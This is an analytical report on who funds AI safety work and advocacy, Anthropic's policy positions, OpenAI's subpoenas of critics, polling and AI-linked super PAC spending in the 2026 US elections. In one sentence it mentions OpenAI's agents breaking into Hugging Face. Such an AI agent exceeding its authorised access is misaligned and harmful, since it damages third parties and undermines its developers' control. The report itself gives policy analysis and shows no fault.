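The largest donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They provide most of the money for Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, which also include global health and farm animal welfare. More than $200 million of that came from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

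*AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates how much each major funder gives to AI safety. The table shows six of these funders and each one's share of their combined giving.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Share in 2025 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (mainly Moskovitz and Tuna) | $400 million | $1 billion | 75% | 57% |
| Longview Philanthropy (advises several donors) | $60 million | $350 million | 11% | 20% |
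| Survival and Flourishing Fund (Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer) | $35 million | $30 million | 7% | 2% |
| Macroscopic (a Swiss nonprofit) | $30 million | $100 million | 6% | 6% |
| Schmidt Sciences (Eric and Wendy Schmidt) | $10 million | $20 million | 2% | 1% |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | 0% | 14% |

These figures are rough because the bulletin counts some money twice when one funder gives to another, and its 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the organisation's own. With the lower figure, Coefficient Giving's share is still 72 percent, so one couple probably provided more than half of the six funders' total that year.

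The table leaves out AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, and government money. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs a fund for alignment research that has reached £27 million, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025 alone. The fund's partners include Amazon, Anthropic and Canada's equivalent institute.

### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described how this money had reached the people writing AI bills. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created. Horizon paid its fellows' salaries while they worked in Senate offices, congressional committees and federal departments, which a 1970 law allows. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three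 main allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI.

Open Philanthropy also funded many of the outside experts Congress consulted. It gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $97 million in two grants, and in spring 2023 it gave the RAND Corporation more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity. That April a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, emailed colleagues at another network a detailed licensing proposal, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND told Politico that the proposal wasn't final and that funders don't influence its recommendations.

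Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, called the fellowships a conflict of interest. Horizon replied that it pursues no particular policy, doesn't assign fellows to offices and doesn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. However, Politico found a 2022 document saying that the programme would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said that candidates didn't need any particular worldview.

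The critics' demand for disclosure is reasonable whatever one thinks of AI, because voters should know who pays the people drafting a bill. But the fellowships don't look like a partisan operation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans and six with Democrats. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia also supported a group of congressional AI fellows, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The licensing law that the critics in Politico feared never passed.

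Some of the same donors also pay for journalism. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays the salaries of reporters it places at outlets such as Bloomberg, Time and the Guardian. The centre's funders include Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. An outlet that accepts such a reporter should tell its readers about the funding.

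### Did the donors spend $1 billion?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she attributes their spread to Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who is now in prison for fraud. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that David Sacks cited her research in November 2025 when he accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of using $1 billion to turn the public against AI.

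Weiss-Blatt explained the total in a social media post preserved in *Test Information Space*, a collection of saved links. She started with two summaries of public data, which gave $500 million and $883 million. Neither included $665 million held by the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so she added it and got roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. About half of the total therefore comes from a gift of cryptocurrency that the institute received in 2021, and the institute had not necessarily spent that money on warning people about AI.

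A running total of $1 billion for the whole field was plausible in 2025 but is too low now. Coefficient Giving alone committed $519 million over 2024 and 2025 and expects to double that in 2026.

Sacks was wrong about what the money is for. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will do alignment research. Coefficient Giving also approved more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. These grants don't pay for advertisements. For comparison, the Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on its programme for online creators, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026).

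But the donors did want to persuade people. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, they had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the previous decade trying to convince elite institutions that AI might threaten humanity's survival. That work also supplied staff to AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Whether the money also made the public distrust AI depends on what the public believes and why.

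The length of Weiss-Blatt's list can also mislead. Roytburg notes that it includes university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs, so a single writer and a large institute may each count as one entry. The list is most useful as a warning against double-counting opinions. If 50 organisations with the same main donor all say that AI is dangerous, a legislator has heard fewer than 50 independent opinions.

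### Is Anthropic pursuing regulatory capture?

In October 2025 Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and runs its policy work, published the essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He compared people facing AI to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, except that when the people turn on the light, some of the creatures are real. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes his argument that the technology is "more akin to something grown than something made" and that its makers don't fully understand it.

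Sacks responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*. Clark answered that working with start-ups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and shown it the importance of a federal standard.

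If Sacks is right, we should expect Anthropic to support rules that burden its rivals more than itself. The table lists Anthropic's positions and the companies that would bear most of the cost of each.

| Rule | Who would bear most of the cost | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| A licence to build advanced AI | New companies | Clark opposed it in 2023, saying it "looks like picking winners" |
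| Enforcement before any harm, in SB 1047 | The largest developers | Asked legislators to weaken it |
| SB 53 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue, including Anthropic | Supported it |
| Safety tests for all sufficiently capable models | Developers that haven't built such testing, and open-weight developers whose models fail | Supports it |
| Action against industrial-scale distillation | Cheaper rivals that train on other companies' outputs | Supports it |

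Sacks's charge is weakest on SB 53, because nearly all start-ups are exempt from the law. Anthropic may still have gained a little. It already published a safety framework, so complying took less new work for it than for any large competitor that had done less. But Gizmodo reports that OpenAI said it was "pleased" with the law and that Meta called it a step in the right direction. A company seeking regulatory capture would have benefited much more from licensing, and Clark spoke against licensing when OpenAI's Sam Altman was asking Congress for it.

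The charge is much stronger on distillation. A crackdown would make it harder for cheap competitors to catch up with Anthropic, and, as Mike Masnick argued in the summer of 2026, it wouldn't make a dangerous model safer. The restrictions on chip sales to China that Anthropic supports would also help it commercially by holding back Chinese developers. Dario Amodei gives security reasons for both policies, and he may well believe them. But because both would also benefit Anthropic commercially, outsiders can't tell from its support for them whether principle or profit matters more to the company.

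Cases where a company's principles conflict with its commercial interests are more informative. When Anthropic refused to drop its last two restrictions on military use of Claude, the Pentagon's response put billions of dollars of Anthropic's revenue at risk. That dispute was over a contract, not SB 53, and Anthropic may have gained admirers among customers and engineers. Still, a company that only pretended to have principles would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms.

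Albergotti, who has covered technology companies for years, thinks Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quotes a harsher critic, the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who agrees that Anthropic's staff are worried but thinks this makes the company hypocritical. Shapira argues that a company that warns about AI while building it makes building AI seem acceptable for everyone else, an objection Anthropic can't answer by proving its sincerity.

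### What the donors stand to gain

The donors have financial and personal ties to AI companies. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, which it says was for safety work. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021 and has said he would put any returns back into philanthropy. Tallinn was another early investor. When Politico investigated in 2023, an Open Philanthropy official, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

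If these ties influence the donors, they should make the donors too lenient toward AI companies. A halt to frontier training, such as the one MIRI proposes, would wipe out most of Anthropic's value, whereas modest rules that a careful company can easily meet might increase it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who endorsed SB 1047, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies". He thinks they hesitate to propose solutions that would hurt those companies too much. Sacks makes the opposite complaint, that donors pay people to exaggerate the danger. The donors' investments are a less likely motive for doing that.

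Weiss-Blatt has also, perhaps unintentionally, collected evidence against a profit motive. Her Techdirt article *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* argues that effective altruism attracted recruits by promoting anti-malaria bed nets while its leaders cared most about AI and other existential risks. She quotes William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, writing in 2012 that such risks "dwarfed" global poverty in importance. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote that the rest of the movement mattered mainly because it brought people to "the actual plot".

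Some recruits had reason to feel misled, and one later complained that his career adviser seemed to have a hidden agenda to push him into AI. But Yudkowsky and MacAskill made their remarks before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Nobody was making money from frontier models then, so they can't have invented their worry about AI to protect those companies.

The conflict of interest is likely to become more serious. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares to the public, and many of their employees and founders have pledged equity to charity. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), which is hostile to effective altruism, predicts this will release well over $100 billion for philanthropy, with much of it going through groups like Coefficient Giving and Longview. Even if the total is much smaller, a group that checks Anthropic's safety claims could soon depend on donors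 who got rich from Anthropic shares.

### The critique from the left

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres also think that talk of extinction serves rich technologists, but they reject Sacks's politics. Gebru is a computer scientist who lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. Torres is a philosopher who used to support longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority.

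*The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) uses the acronym in its title for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. It traces these ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics and argues that they drive the race to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a system that could do almost any intellectual task. In this account, people who promise that AGI will bring utopia and people who warn that it will kill everyone belong to the same tradition. Both groups treat AGI as the most important thing in the world and think that people like themselves should control it.

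Gebru and Torres say that companies meanwhile avoid responsibility for the harm they do now, such as exploiting the low-paid workers who label data. They also argue on engineering grounds that developers should build narrower systems with a defined purpose, because nobody can test a system that is supposed to do everything.

Other critics also worry about misplaced attention. AlgorithmWatch, a European digital-rights group, objects that a focus on humanity's survival can look neutral while drawing attention away from harms that are immediate but harder to quantify. The AI researcher Deborah Raji told Politico that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would pass one AI law and then lose interest.

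The history partly supports Gebru and Torres. Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong, the online forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. In 2024 he wrote that its ideas had clearly influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies, a statement Weiss-Blatt quotes as a boast. Given that influence and the early money for OpenAI and Anthropic, it is fair to say that people who feared AI helped start the race they now want to slow. But an idea's origins don't determine whether it is true, so the link to eugenics isn't evidence of whether an AI system could escape its developer's control.

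Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about extinction distract people from present harms. Their paper, *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), reports three experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation.

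The study covers members of the public, not busy legislators, but the legislative record doesn't show much crowding out either. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in the first half of 2025, before any of the three catastrophic-risk laws existed. Congress has passed no catastrophic-risk law, but in 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images, real or AI-generated, published without consent. Raji and Venkatasubramanian could answer that Congress still hasn't passed a general law on AI bias or privacy, but there are other explanations for that, including the administration's attacks on rules against algorithmic bias.

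Opponents of regulation can't use this critique without accepting its conclusion, which favors regulation. Gebru and her co-authors on the language-model paper responded to the 2023 pause letter by asking for more regulation, including a requirement that companies document their training data. California's AB 2013, which xAI is fighting in court, requires something similar.

### When should a funder's interest count?

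In 1967 Harvard nutritionists published a review that played down the evidence linking sugar to heart disease and blamed fat. Nearly 50 years later, researchers found documents showing that a sugar trade group had paid for the review and chosen some of the studies. Readers in 1967 could not have known this. A funder's interest is a reason for doubt when readers have to trust the author, for example about which results he left out or why he weighed the evidence as he did.

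The funder matters much less when other people can check the work. If a laboratory funded by Moskovitz reports that an open-weight model can guide a beginner through a dangerous experiment, a laboratory funded by a16z can download the same model and repeat the test. If it gets the same result, who paid for the first test no longer matters. Critics would need the developer's permission to repeat a test on a closed model, which is a good argument for outside audits.

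Estimates of the chance of extinction are much more like the Harvard review. They depend on judgement, nobody can rerun them, and donors tend to fund people who already take the danger seriously. The agreement of so many funded experts should therefore count for less. But it is a fallacy to treat the loss of a reason to believe the warning as a reason to believe that AI is safe.

Weiss-Blatt mostly avoids the fallacy. She asks journalists to report who is behind a warning, and says she isn't asking them to denounce it. But she then calls the extinction scenarios "riddled with holes" without identifying any, and an argument about funding can't show that the scenarios are flawed.

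Anyone who applies the test to Moskovitz also has to apply it to Sacks. In July 2025, while Sacks was advising the president on AI, his venture capital firm led a $22 million investment in Vultron, which sells AI tools to government contractors. Vultron's press release mentioned his White House job, according to Gizmodo. Sacks and his firm say they have sold much of their stake in AI. His arguments against state AI laws may still be right, and readers can judge them by looking at what those laws do.

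Concentrated funding can also distort a field when every researcher is honest, because people who doubt the field's central idea may keep quiet even if the donor has never asked them to. A biosecurity researcher in Washington, who stayed anonymous to avoid losing funding, complained in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* that policy experts had skipped the research into whether there is a risk at all. One anonymous complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but it is more worrying than any of the grant totals. Open Philanthropy told Politico that it funds many people who don't share its concerns about catastrophe, and publishing more of their work would be a good answer to the complaint.

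### Worry without the grants

Safety researchers answer that the fear predates the donors. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

They also point to scientists who didn't need the money. Geoffrey Hinton left a well-paid job at Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Yoshua Bengio is a less clear example, since Open Philanthropy gave his Montreal institute $2.4 million for safety research in 2017. But with his reputation he could easily have found money for other work.

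The broadest evidence is a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent. The median answer was 5 percent, or 10 percent for one wording of the question. Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, has taken money from Open Philanthropy, and most of the researchers it contacted didn't reply, so those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. But it would be hard to argue that donors bought the opinions of so many researchers in a field where most people don't work on safety.

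A 5 percent chance of an event that would kill everyone is alarming, but it also means that the typical respondent thought the event very unlikely. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims that the whole species is in imminent danger. Their view is compatible with the survey, which didn't ask whether the danger was imminent, but not with the most confident predictions of doom.

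In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed a statement urging the White House to slow their own companies down, according to Pirate Wires. Many of them own shares that could lose value if the government agreed.

Safety researchers add that far richer people want AI development to go faster. The six funders in the table expect to give about $1.75 billion to AI safety in 2026, while Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion, more than 400 times as much. The comparison exaggerates the political imbalance because the companies spend most of that money on data centres, but it shows how much they have at stake. Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, and by then Silicon Valley firms and investors were preparing to put more than $100 million into super PACs. If having rich backers discredited a cause, it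 would discredit the case against AI regulation even more than the case for it.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI tried to find out through the courts who was funding its critics. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, was suing to stop it from restructuring as a more conventional business. OpenAI suspected that he or other rivals were behind some of the nonprofits that opposed the plan. It subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The groups called the demands too broad and said that OpenAI was trying to intimidate them.

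One was Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047 and was campaigning for SB 53. A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to the home of its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, while legislators were debating SB 53. Calvin said OpenAI wanted his private messages about the bill. thezvi's *OpenAI #15* reprints the account in which Calvin calls the episode "the most stressful period of my professional life" and accuses OpenAI of trying to intimidate critics into silence.

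OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He said that Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit, so OpenAI wanted to know about conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. He added that sheriffs routinely deliver subpoenas, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but only submitted comments about harmonising it with other standards. That understates OpenAI's letter to California's governor, which asked the state to leave AI laboratories to federal rules.

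Kwon had a point about Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring. A court may reasonably want to know whether a party to a lawsuit is paying for supposedly independent support. But that could be checked with Encode's donor list, and perhaps its emails with Musk's staff, without asking for a lawyer's messages about a safety bill.

The explanation fits the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, less well. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, pointed out that the group had said Musk ran xAI so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison". OpenAI subpoenaed the group's communications with journalists and lawmakers, among others. *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* reports Johnston's claim that insurers then refused to cover the group because of news stories about the subpoena. He suggested that making an organisation uninsurable is another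 way to limit what it can say. Some of OpenAI's staff were uneasy too, including Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, who wrote publicly that the affair "doesn't seem great".

The First Amendment doesn't bind OpenAI, but it can limit a private company's subpoena because courts punish anyone who ignores one. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama obtain the civil-rights group's membership list, because exposure would frighten people away from joining. The Ninth Circuit applied the same principle to a private lawsuit in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010) and protected a political campaign's internal messages about strategy. That ruling would help a group like Encode keep its planning private, though it might not cover emails to journalists and legislators. A small nonprofit also has to pay a lawyer to make the argument.

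Nonprofits that want to criticise OpenAI may soon have to consider the chance of a grant from the OpenAI Foundation as well as the risk of another subpoena. The foundation expects to become the third-largest of the six funders in the table in 2026. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* notes that the foundation shares all but one of its board members with OpenAI's business.

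## Is public concern about AI manufactured, and what did the 2026 elections show?

David Sacks attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex" in November 2025, saying its donors had turned Americans against AI. Roytburg reports that Sacks cited a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Sacks blamed the difference on "propaganda money". If he was right, legislators who respond to public worry about AI are in effect responding to a few donors.

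### Where the 39 percent comes from

For the survey behind these numbers, Ipsos asked 23,685 adults in 32 countries in April and May 2024 whether they agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks (Capstick 2025, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*). Americans were pessimistic, but so were people in some other rich countries. Only 40 percent of Canadians and 36 percent of Dutch respondents agreed. Money spent on persuading policymakers in Washington is unlikely to explain why the Dutch were more pessimistic than Americans.

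Ipsos had asked the same question in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. According to the World Economic Forum's *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (2022), 35 percent of Americans, 32 percent of Canadians and 31 percent of the French agreed. So Americans had become slightly more optimistic by 2024, even though the pause letter and the statement on extinction had come out since the first survey.

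Sacks could reply that optimism rose by only 4 points in the United States over the same period, compared with 8 to 10 points in Canada, Germany and France. Warnings about AI may explain part of the gap, and so may distrust of the people who would have to control AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 31 percent of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed.

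The Chinese figure should also be read with some caution, because Ipsos warned in *Global Opinions and Expectations about AI* (2022) that its online samples in mainland China tend to be more urban, educated or affluent than the population. China is not unusual in its region, since 80 percent of Indonesians and 77 percent of Thais also saw more benefits than drawbacks in 2024.

### What Americans worry about

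More recent polls fit Sacks's theory better, because worry has grown along with the donors' budgets. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported in December 2025 that 63 percent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years earlier. But AI use had also grown, with nearly half of voters using it at least monthly, 6 points more than in June.

The table shows five polls from roughly the following year. The NBC News figures come from Newsmax's *Poll* (2026), the AP-NORC figures from Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), and the CNBC figures from UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. NDTV Profit reports NBC's exit poll of voters in the November elections.

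| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| NBC News, February–March 2026 | Do AI's risks outweigh its benefits? | 57% yes; 34% said the opposite |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% too fast; 27% about right; 8% too slow |
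| CNBC, autumn 2026 | Should companies pause advanced AI until Congress passes rules? | 52% yes; 32% no |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Will AI harm society more than it helps? | About two-thirds yes |

Voters in both parties are worried about AI, Democrats more than Republicans. About three-quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. In the NBC survey, Republicans were evenly split between positive and negative feelings about AI, while Democrats were negative by 56 percent to 20. Most voters trusted neither party over the other to handle AI. Twenty percent said the Republicans would do better, and 19 percent said the Democrats.

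Advocacy groups also commission polls, and they can choose the wording. In August 2023 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, published a YouGov poll in which 72 percent wanted to slow AI down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The think tank's position is a reason to discount those figures a little, but polls by Fox News, the Associated Press and CNBC, which aren't AI safety groups, had results in the same direction.

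People's reasons for worrying about AI are a better test of Sacks's claim than the number who worry, because the donors mostly warn about catastrophe. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports that in April 2026, 63 percent of voters said AI hurts privacy and 56 percent said it hurts American job creation. Stanford HAI reports that 64 percent of Americans expect AI to leave fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's fears of cheating, bias and job loss "are not the ones the billionaires talk about".

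Adelstein's answer was better in 2025 than it is now. In September 2026, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though even more worried that people would use models to harm others, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, which is very close to what the donors have been saying for years.

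Donor-funded warnings probably have some effect on public concern, since Hoes and Gilardi's experiments showed that headlines about catastrophe make readers more worried about it. But by September 2026 the public had also read about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, and heads of AI companies were asking for a slowdown. Some of the fear is also much older. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the pollsters' reporters that his main worry was self-driving trucks taking his job, and then brought up *The Terminator*, a film from 1984.

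Donors may well have added to the fear that AI will escape human control, but their influence is a poor explanation for a truck driver's worry about his job.

### What the polls leave out

A person can support slower development without supporting any particular law. In the CBS poll, people wanted to slow AI down, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China, two goals that would be hard to combine. The polls also don't settle whether the states or Congress should write the rules. When Fox News asked in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress.

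The polls also don't show how much AI affects people's votes. In the NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. But CBS News (2026) reports that about nine in ten voters said the same of the cost of living, and about as many said it of government corruption.

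NBC also asked voters to name the country's most important issue. *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026), a summary of the exit poll in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, lists the six options voters could choose from, and AI wasn't one of them. The economy came first with 39 percent and the state of democracy second with 33 percent.

The phrase "AI and data centres" also combines different concerns. A voter whose electricity bill has gone up gives the same answer as a voter who fears an engineered virus, but SB 53 would do nothing about electricity bills.

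### Two networks of super PACs

By the time of these polls, technology companies and investors were spending heavily on congressional races through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the companies and investors copied this method from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to punish its critics and reward its friends in both parties.

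Most of the money came through two networks. The table draws on Sledge, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), and WYSU (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Began | August 2025 | Some months later |
| Raised | Over $140 million by April 2026 | $80 million, through its nonprofit, Public First Action |
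| Best-known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic, which gave half of the nonprofit's money; Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million |
| Stated aim | Rapid development under one national framework | Stronger safeguards, and no federal freeze on state laws without them |
| Arms | Think Big (Democrats), American Mission (Republicans) | Jobs and Democracy (Democrats), Defending Our Values (Republicans) |

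The two networks disagree less than their opposing advertisements suggest. According to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, both support some safeguards, including protection for children online. They disagree mainly over pre-emption.

Hardly any of this reached voters. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an American Mission advertisement that called a congressional candidate, Chris Gober, a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology investment only as a way to "defeat China". The other side's advertisements were similar. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) quotes one for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported: "President Trump said it best, 'Celeste Maloy will never let you down.'" Another praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. People who voted for these candidates because of the advertisements were therefore not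 voting on AI.

### The Bores primary

The largest fight was the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, was running. Think Big spent more than $8 million against him, and Jobs and Democracy spent about $15 million supporting him. An observer quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) thought that one junior member of Congress wouldn't have much effect on AI law, and that the networks really wanted to send a message to other candidates.

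Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 35 percent to 39. The result is hard to interpret, though, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Voters had little chance to choose between more regulation and less. The result doesn't show that money decides elections either, since Bores had nearly twice as much outside AI money behind him as against him. Attack advertisements may still have accounted for his four-point loss, but no one can tell from the totals.

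The win damaged Leading the Future. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's staff strongly objected. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he wouldn't give again.

### Who won in November

Both networks claimed success in the general election. NDTV Profit counts 41 winners among the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future (85 percent), with two races still undecided, and 10 among the 17 backed by Public First (59 percent). This looks like a clear victory for the industry.

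A network's win rate mostly reflects which races it entered. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Molly White, who tracks technology money in politics, shows how misleading a win rate can be in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. It advertised a success rate of about 92 percent, although it had spent roughly half its money backing losers.

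The AI networks almost entirely avoided close general-election races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested ones. Leading the Future and American Mission, a closely linked super PAC, then made an exception for Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost. Reports of their spending on her range from $2 million for American Mission alone to $4.8 million for both groups.

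American Mission also spent more than $500,000 each on Republicans in Montana and North Carolina who lost. Public First's Republican arm spent about $1.6 million to help Scott Singer in Florida's 25th district, including on attacks against a primary rival. Singer lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Think Big had supported in his own primary.

Public First could cite the House victories of Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, one of the legislators behind Colorado's repealed AI law. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, opposed two candidates, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and the Montana Republican Aaron Flint, and both lost. It also spent $300,000 supporting the woman who beat Gomez, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

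The spending totals also differ by source. NDTV Profit gives at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First, about $117 million in total. Stan gives $79 million for all AI super PACs, and CNBC had counted about $78.5 million by 20 October. The lower totals cover only races for Congress, while the higher ones probably include state races, gifts to other committees and running costs. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the race for governor of Florida, and Public First gave $3 million to a separate committee supporting Wiener.

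Winning candidates don't always take the positions their backers want. The Florida candidate, Byron Donalds, won and supported state AI rules that Leading the Future's donors oppose. Representative Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails" and said that AI "could also destroy our kids".

### Was it a mandate for AI safety?

*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Democratic Representative Greg Casar calling the 2026 election results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Lau and colleagues write that voters appear to have given Congress a mandate to deal with AI policy.

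But Democrats won nearly everywhere, whatever they said about AI. They ended up with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. In the NBC exit poll, 63 percent of voters disapproved of President Trump's performance, and 44 percent said they had voted for a House candidate partly to oppose him. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were also angry about prices and the war with Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out. The Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican group with no particular interest in AI, spent more than $558 million and lost its five most expensive races.

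So Graham's defeat is weak evidence about AI, even though Trump had won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024 and her opponent called her "Data Center Darline". To find out whether AI won votes, researchers would have to compare Democrats who campaigned on it with Democrats in similar districts who didn't. Doug Fiefia's victory over a sitting senator in Utah is only one race, but it is harder to attribute to the Democratic wave because he is a Republican and won in a primary.

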